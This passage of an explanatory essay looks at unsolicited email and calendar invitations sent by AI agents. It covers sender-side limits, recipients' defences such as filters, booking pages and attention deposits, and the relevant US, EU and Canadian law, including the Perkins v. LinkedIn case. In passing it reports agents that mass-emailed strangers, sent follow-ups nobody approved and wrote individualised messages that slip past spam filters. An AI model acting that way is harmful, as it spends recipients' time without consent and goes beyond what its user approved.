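| Correction | Repairs it with 12 more notices | Can't undo the 132 disclosures | Takes up more of their time |

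These measures work better together. Suppose the agent places a private hold on Tuesday and writes a separate proposal to each of 12 suppliers. The eight proposals to people the manager already knows go out after a ten-minute delay, while the four to strangers stay in the drafts folder. If the manager notices after six minutes that Tuesday is the wrong day, they can cancel the eight proposals before any supplier sees them. If they notice after 20 minutes, eight suppliers need a correction, but the agent hasn't put a wrong entry on anyone's calendar outside the company, and the four strangers have received nothing.

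All these measures may fail if the manager never notices that the day is wrong. The eight proposals go out with the error, and the manager may well send the four drafts unchanged.

### What the restrictions cost the sender

People use agents to avoid doing the work themselves, and an agent that drafts, waits and asks for approval leaves them with some of it. The manager may want the call arranged overnight, which may be the only time a supplier on the other side of the world is at work. Small firms could lose the most, since they often have nobody else to write their enquiries.

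Messages with any real value would mostly still be worth sending. If an enquiry is worth $2 to a small firm, the owner can spend 50 cents' worth of time checking it and still come out ahead. The owner would drop only messages worth less than 50 cents to the firm, which is about the value of the time a recipient spends reading each one. A few of those would have been worth much more to the recipient, but most would probably not be missed.

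The operator can also relax the restrictions for known recipients and for routine messages the recipient expects, such as confirmation of a time the supplier picked. A cancellation the manager has ordered should go out immediately, because delay wastes more of the supplier's time. Reminders should stay under a cap, even though they may feel routine to the manager.

Even with known suppliers, the agent should need approval to attach a file or add someone to a thread, because a leaked price list is most likely to harm people who already do business with the company. The agent could otherwise handle most of the correspondence with these eight suppliers on its own, and the manager could check the four drafts to strangers in about two and a half minutes.

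Relaxing the rules does little to help a company whose agent is meant to write to strangers, for example to find sales leads. Almost every message the agent sends is a first contact, so the restrictions would take away much of the time it saves. The recipients of these messages also have the least reason to expect them.

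## What recipients can refuse and what the law gives them

A company that uses an agent to find sales leads has little reason to restrain it, so recipients have to protect themselves. They can look for labels, unsubscribe, filter their mail or publish a booking page. The law gives them further rights, but mostly against people who are selling something.

### Labels and unsubscribe links

A label at the top of an email can tell the recipient that an agent wrote it, and for whom. A supplier who sees the label might check the date twice, or ask the manager to confirm an order before making 40,000 boxes. But the supplier still has to deal with the email. The thank-you email that Rob Pike received ended, in the copy Willison published, with a notice that the reader was dealing with an AI system, and the email still infuriated him.

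Labels would save more time if mail programs could use them to sort messages. But labelled messages might then land in a folder that people rarely open, which would give senders a reason to leave the label off.

An unsubscribe link lets the recipient refuse further messages. According to Koebler, the iLands link can cover either an individual email or all iLands emails. Only the second option would have helped much with the 40 emails Jeff Sebo received. For that option to work, the platform needs one list of people who have refused, and its software must check that list before any agent, including those users create later, sends an email or a meeting invitation.

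Even if one refusal covers every agent of an operator, someone who hears from agents on ten platforms has to unsubscribe ten times. Such a refusal also blocks too much when it applies to the largest operators. A supplier that refused all email from Microsoft's agents could lose orders from half its customers. A large operator would do better to let people refuse unsolicited messages from its agents while still accepting replies and orders.

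### Filters for unknown senders

A spam filter can block a message before it takes up anyone's attention. Koebler credits Google and other email providers with largely solving the spam problem. But spam filters rely partly on recognising bulk mail, and an agent can write each message individually and send it from an ordinary account.

Recipients can also treat all strangers differently from known senders. Google Calendar users can choose to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after responding to the invitation email. Either of the stricter settings keeps a stranger's meeting off the calendar, but the invitation email can still arrive.

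The email service HEY goes further and holds the first message from every new sender until the recipient decides whether to hear from them. Unlike the usual approval gate, this one gives the decision to the person who has to deal with the message. But each decision takes some attention, and 40 agents with 40 addresses would require 40 decisions. The filter also wouldn't catch a known sender's mistakes, so the furniture maker's six existing suppliers would still get the invitation for the wrong day.

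How strict a filter should be depends on how much messages from strangers are worth to the recipient. If a packaging firm gets 20 unsolicited emails a week and each costs 50 cents to read, blocking them all would save $520 a year. One decent order from a new customer could be worth more than that, so the firm will probably keep reading them. Pike has less to lose than the firm does by blocking strangers.

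### Booking pages

A booking page shows the hours someone has offered for meetings, and anyone with the link can reserve one. A supplier who offers Tuesdays between two and four has agreed in advance to give up that time, so an agent that books Tuesday at three has a kind of permission it wouldn't have if it put a meeting directly on the supplier's calendar. The supplier can also set the length of a meeting, require a day's notice, limit the number of bookings and ask what the meeting is about.

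A supplier who publishes a booking page consents to meetings at the times offered, but not necessarily on every subject. Salespeople can also book through a page meant for customers, and an agent can fill every free slot in a few minutes. A limit of two bookings a day protects the rest of the supplier's time, but two worthless bookings can then shut out a customer. The page also doesn't reduce email.

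Twelve suppliers, each with a booking page, might have no free hour in common. The agent could book a separate call with each one, which would keep the competitors apart, but the manager would have to attend them all.

### Charging strangers for attention

Some booking services let people charge for an appointment. Computer scientists and economists have proposed requiring email senders to either spend computing time or pay money.

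#### Computational postage

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message. The puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the date, so the sender can't reuse an old answer. Solving it takes a moderate amount of computation, but the recipient's computer can check the answer almost instantly and reject mail without a valid one.

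If each puzzle took ten seconds, one processor could send at most 8,640 messages a day. That would be a serious obstacle for someone sending millions, but not for the manager who wants to send a second reminder to 400 packaging firms. Those puzzles would take 67 minutes of processor time, which costs a few cents, and the agent could do the work overnight.

#### A refundable deposit

The attention bond that Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash proposed charges money instead. The recipient names a price, and a sender who isn't on the recipient's list of accepted contacts has to deposit that amount with a third party. After seeing the message, the recipient either takes the money or lets the sender have it back.

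Suppose each of the 400 firms asks for 50 cents, the cost of reading the reminder. The manager has to deposit $200 and still expects the reminder to bring in $60. The result depends on how many firms keep the money:

| Share of firms that keep the deposit | Deposits lost | Manager's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $60 gain |
| 10% | $20 | $40 gain |
| 30% | $60 | Nothing |
| 50% | $100 | $40 loss |
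| 90% | $180 | $120 loss |

A manager who expects more than 30% of the firms to keep the deposit won't send all 400 reminders, but might ask the agent to pick the 40 firms most likely to be interested. If those include the one firm that will reply, and half of the 40 keep the deposit, the manager loses $10 in deposits and has a net gain of $50. The deposit therefore rewards the manager for choosing recipients carefully.

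A refund also protects messages that recipients want. A fixed charge of 50 cents would stop a sender from making an enquiry worth 40 cents to them and $5 to the supplier who receives it. With a deposit, the sender can still write if they are confident that the supplier will return the money.

The deposit's effect depends largely on who gets the money when a recipient does nothing. All 400 firms ignored the first message, and many would also ignore an offer of 50 cents, so the manager could lose very little if the deposit goes back to the sender by default. If recipients keep it by default, some will keep the money for messages they were glad to get.

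#### Why charging did not catch on

Neither kind of charge works well until many people use it. A supplier who demanded a deposit when no one else did would stop hearing from new customers, and senders have no reason to set up an account until recipients demand one. Handling very small payments across borders can also cost more than the payments are worth.

Spammers could also avoid the charges, because many send mail from computers they have hijacked, so other people would pay. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton argued in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004) that a puzzle hard enough to stop such spammers would also stop many legitimate senders. Meanwhile, filters improved, and recipients could use them without anyone else's cooperation. Filters are a weaker reason to do without charges if agents can write messages that filters don't recognise as spam.

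LinkedIn has a similar system for its paid messages to strangers. The sender spends a credit on each message and gets it back if the recipient responds within 90 days. Otherwise, LinkedIn keeps the money and the recipient gets nothing.

### What the law requires

The law treats these three unwanted messages differently. In the first, an agent offers a freelance writer research for $25, as the iLands agents did. The second is a thank-you note like the one to Pike. The third is the furniture maker's invitation to one of the four suppliers from the trade directory.

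#### The United States

The findings in the U.S. *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003* count "time spent accessing, reviewing, and discarding such mail" among the costs to recipients. Yet the Act lets anyone send a commercial email to a stranger without consent. Congress described the recipient's right as a right to decline "additional" commercial email. Every commercial email, including the first, must have an honest sender line and subject, be identified as an advertisement, give a postal address and offer a way to opt out. After a recipient opts out, the sender has ten business days to stop.

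Most of these rules apply only if an email's main purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. According to the business guide from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, the Act covers individual emails as well as bulk mail, and email between businesses. The $25 research offer is therefore commercial even if the agent sends it to only one person. The thank-you note promotes nothing for sale. The furniture maker wants to buy packaging, so its invitation probably isn't an advertisement either.

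More than one person can be responsible for an email. The Act applies to anyone who "initiates" it, which includes paying or persuading another person to send it. In *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc*, a US appeals court applied this definition to invitations to a promotional event. Power Ventures, a social networking company, had offered its users a reward for recruiting friends. When a user clicked "Yes, I do!", Power could create an event on Facebook, and Facebook then emailed invitations to the user's friends. People received more than 60,000 of these emails. The court held that the users, Power and Facebook had all initiated them (Graber, 2016). The users had clicked to agree, Power had used their data, and Facebook had designed and sent the emails.

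By the same reasoning, a manager who approves an agent's sales email and the agent's operator could both be responsible. The Act exempts "routine conveyance", meaning the automatic handling of an email whose recipients another person has chosen. An operator would have trouble relying on that exemption if its agent chose the recipients.

Graber also held that a "from" line is accurate if it correctly names any one of the people who initiated the message. An agent can therefore write in the manager's name without breaking the Act's rule on false sender information. The Act also doesn't require the agent to mention AI.

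An opt-out binds only the "sender", which the Act defines as someone who initiates the message and whose product, service or website it promotes. If 40 iLands users each offered their own services, each might count as a separate sender, and opting out of one user's emails would not stop emails from the other 39. The link that lets recipients refuse all iLands emails may go further than the Act requires.

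Recipients can complain to the FTC, but the Act doesn't let them sue. Only the FTC and other federal agencies, the states, and internet providers harmed by the emails can do that. According to the FTC's guide, the maximum penalty is $53,088 for each unlawful email, and a company may also have to compensate consumers, including for "the value of their lost time". A state can seek damages of up to $250 per message on behalf of its residents. Some state laws do let recipients sue over deceptive emails. California's, for example, provides for $1,000 per email.

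#### The European Union

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires consent before anyone sends marketing email to an individual. A company can, however, email its own customers about similar products without that consent if it gives them an easy way to refuse. The directive largely leaves the rules on email sent to companies to the member states. Germany generally requires consent for marketing between businesses too, while France lets companies write to people at work about matters related to their job if the recipients can object.

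The $25 offer to a freelance writer would therefore normally need consent, whereas the thank-you note isn't marketing. The invitation to a supplier is harder to classify. In 2008, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that an enquiry from a would-be buyer can count as advertising, but that a business that publishes its contact details ordinarily agrees to receive enquiries about what it sells. On that view, the supplier's directory listing implies consent to an enquiry from the furniture maker, though perhaps not to a meeting on the supplier's calendar.

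The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to all three messages if an organisation uses a named person's contact details. The organisation needs a legal basis, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests don't outweigh. If it didn't get the address from the person, it must tell them the source, at the latest in its first message to them. Anyone can object to direct marketing at any time, and the organisation must then stop. The GDPR exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, so an individual whose agent sends thank-you notes to friends has none of these duties.

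The GDPR places most of the responsibility on whoever decides why and how to use personal data. For the invitation, that is the furniture maker, even if the agent picked the names. The agent's operator usually acts on the furniture maker's behalf. An operator that sets the agent's goal itself, as Sage did in AI Village, has no customer to share the responsibility with.

Recipients in the European Union have more options than those in the United States. They can complain to a data protection authority, go to court, and claim compensation for actual harm. But harm from a single email can be hard to show. In January 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused compensation to a man who had received one advertising email without his consent, because he had not shown that it had harmed him.

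#### Canada

Canada's anti-spam law, which took effect in 2014, requires consent for any electronic message meant even partly to encourage commercial activity. The American test depends only on the message's main purpose, so a friendly note with a sales pitch at the end is more likely to fall under the Canadian law than the American one.

Consent can be implied by a purchase within the past two years, or by a published work address if the owner hasn't asked people not to send unsolicited messages and the message is relevant to their work. A research offer to a writer who lists an address online might qualify. The thank-you note has no commercial purpose. The law's consent rule also exempts messages that consist solely of an enquiry about the recipient's business, which should cover the furniture maker's invitation if it contains nothing else.

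Under Canada's anti-spam law, a person can break the law by sending an unlawful message or by causing or permitting it to be sent. That wording suits agents well, because a user who gave an agent an open goal and an email account would find it hard to argue that they hadn't permitted the messages it sent. Recipients can report messages to the government, and the regulator can fine a business up to 10 million Canadian dollars. Parliament also gave recipients a right to sue, but the government suspended it in 2017, before it took effect.

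#### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required that people be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system. It doesn't require their consent, and it applies whether or not the message is commercial.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply Article 50 of the EU's AI Act to agents that manage correspondence or make bookings. An agent has to disclose that it is an AI system and whom it is acting for. A developer who can't tell in advance whether an agent will contact people should design it to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. The Commission gives the example of an email with an AI label at the top. A notice buried in the terms of use isn't enough, and neither is a vague word like "assistant". The guidelines are not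 binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

The duty falls on the system's "provider", the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. The furniture maker is the provider if it developed the agent itself. If it bought a finished product, the supplier has to build in the disclosure. An experiment such as AI Village might try to rely on the Act's exclusion for systems that exist solely for scientific research.

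As an exception, a provider need not disclose AI-written text that people have "properly reviewed and sent" as the main correspondents, but the mere possibility of review isn't enough. A draft that the manager reads and sends would probably qualify. An email that goes out at the end of a hold window because nobody cancelled it would not, and approving 400 unread reminders with one click probably wouldn't qualify them either.

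It is also unclear whether an agent that sends messages but can't receive any counts as interacting with recipients. The Commission says an interaction requires the ability to exchange information in both directions. The agent that wrote to Henry Shevlin could not read his reply, so its developer might argue that it wasn't interacting with him. But the Commission also says an AI system can start an interaction by prompting a person to respond.

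A separate part of Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect. For systems on the market before August, the deadline was 2 December 2026. Mail filters could eventually use these marks if the marks survive in the plain text of an email.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities in their country. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. Recipients receive none of this money.

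#### The three messages compared

| | $25 research offer to a freelance writer | Thank-you note | Furniture maker's invitation to a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN-SPAM Act | Allowed without consent, with an opt-out | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| EU marketing rules | Normally needs consent | Not covered | Varies by country |
| GDPR | Needs a legal basis, and the writer can object | Needs a legal basis if an organisation sends it | Needs a legal basis if it uses a named person's details |
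| Canada's anti-spam law | Needs consent, which a published address may imply | Not covered | Exempt from consent if it is only an enquiry |
| Article 50 | AI disclosure, unless a person reviewed and sent it | The same | The same |

The thank-you note made Pike angrier than many advertisements would have, but the spam laws don't cover it because nobody was selling anything. At most, an organisation sending such a note in the EU would have to label it and justify using the recipient's address.

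How the law treats the invitation depends on who sends it. If a packaging firm's agent invited furniture makers to a sales call, the invitation would be an advertisement, and the rules for the research offer would apply. Calling the pitch an event, as Power Ventures did, wouldn't exempt the sender. But a program can put an event on a guest's Google calendar without sending an email. The CAN-SPAM Act covers messages sent to an email address, so it may not apply to an advertisement that appears only on a calendar.

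### Who received the money in *Perkins v. LinkedIn*

LinkedIn's Add Connections feature let members import their email contacts and invite them to connect on the site. If a contact didn't accept, LinkedIn sent up to two reminders. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represented members in a lawsuit over these emails, says in *LinkedIn “Add Connections”* that Judge Lucy Koh found members had agreed to the first invitation but not to the reminders. An agent that follows up without asking could create the same problem, because the sender has approved only the first message.

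LinkedIn argued that a federal law protecting websites from liability for their users' content also covered its reminder emails. The court disagreed, according to *LinkedIn Can’t Shake Publicity Rights Claims Based on Reminder Emails*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog. For the purposes of that ruling, the court accepted that LinkedIn was responsible for the reminders' content and design, and it noted that LinkedIn decided how many to send. The same argument might well fail for an operator whose agent writes the text and decides when to follow up.

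In *Perkins v. Linkedin* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved a $13 million settlement for about 20.8 million people. According to Top Class Actions, current and former LinkedIn members could claim if their name or picture appeared in emails they had used Add Connections to send to non-members between September 2011 and October 2014. About 550,000 people filed claims and stood to get roughly $16 each, according to Faegre Drinker's *Proposed $13 Million Settlement in LinkedIn Privacy Case Awaits Court Approval* (2016). The members' lawyers received $3.25 million, and the nine members who represented the others got $1,500 each.

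The people who received the reminders got nothing for receiving them. The members complained that LinkedIn had used their names to promote itself without permission. If LinkedIn had obtained that permission, the members would have had little to complain about, but their contacts would have received the same emails.

Some people who wrote to the court mentioned the recipients. Diane Kushmer called the reminders an invasion of her contacts' privacy as well as her own. Nora Cordero objected that the reminders pestered people she respected professionally. But Cordero was not eligible to claim, and the court said it did not need to consider objections from people in her position.

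As part of the settlement, LinkedIn began telling members that it might send two reminders, and let them stop any remaining reminders by withdrawing the invitation. This option helps a recipient only if the member who invited them uses it.

If each of the 20.8 million members caused just two reminders, and each reminder took ten seconds to deal with, the recipients' time would be worth about $5.8 million in total at $50 an hour. Each reminder would have taken about 14 cents' worth of its recipient's time, which is less time than it takes to fill in a claim form.
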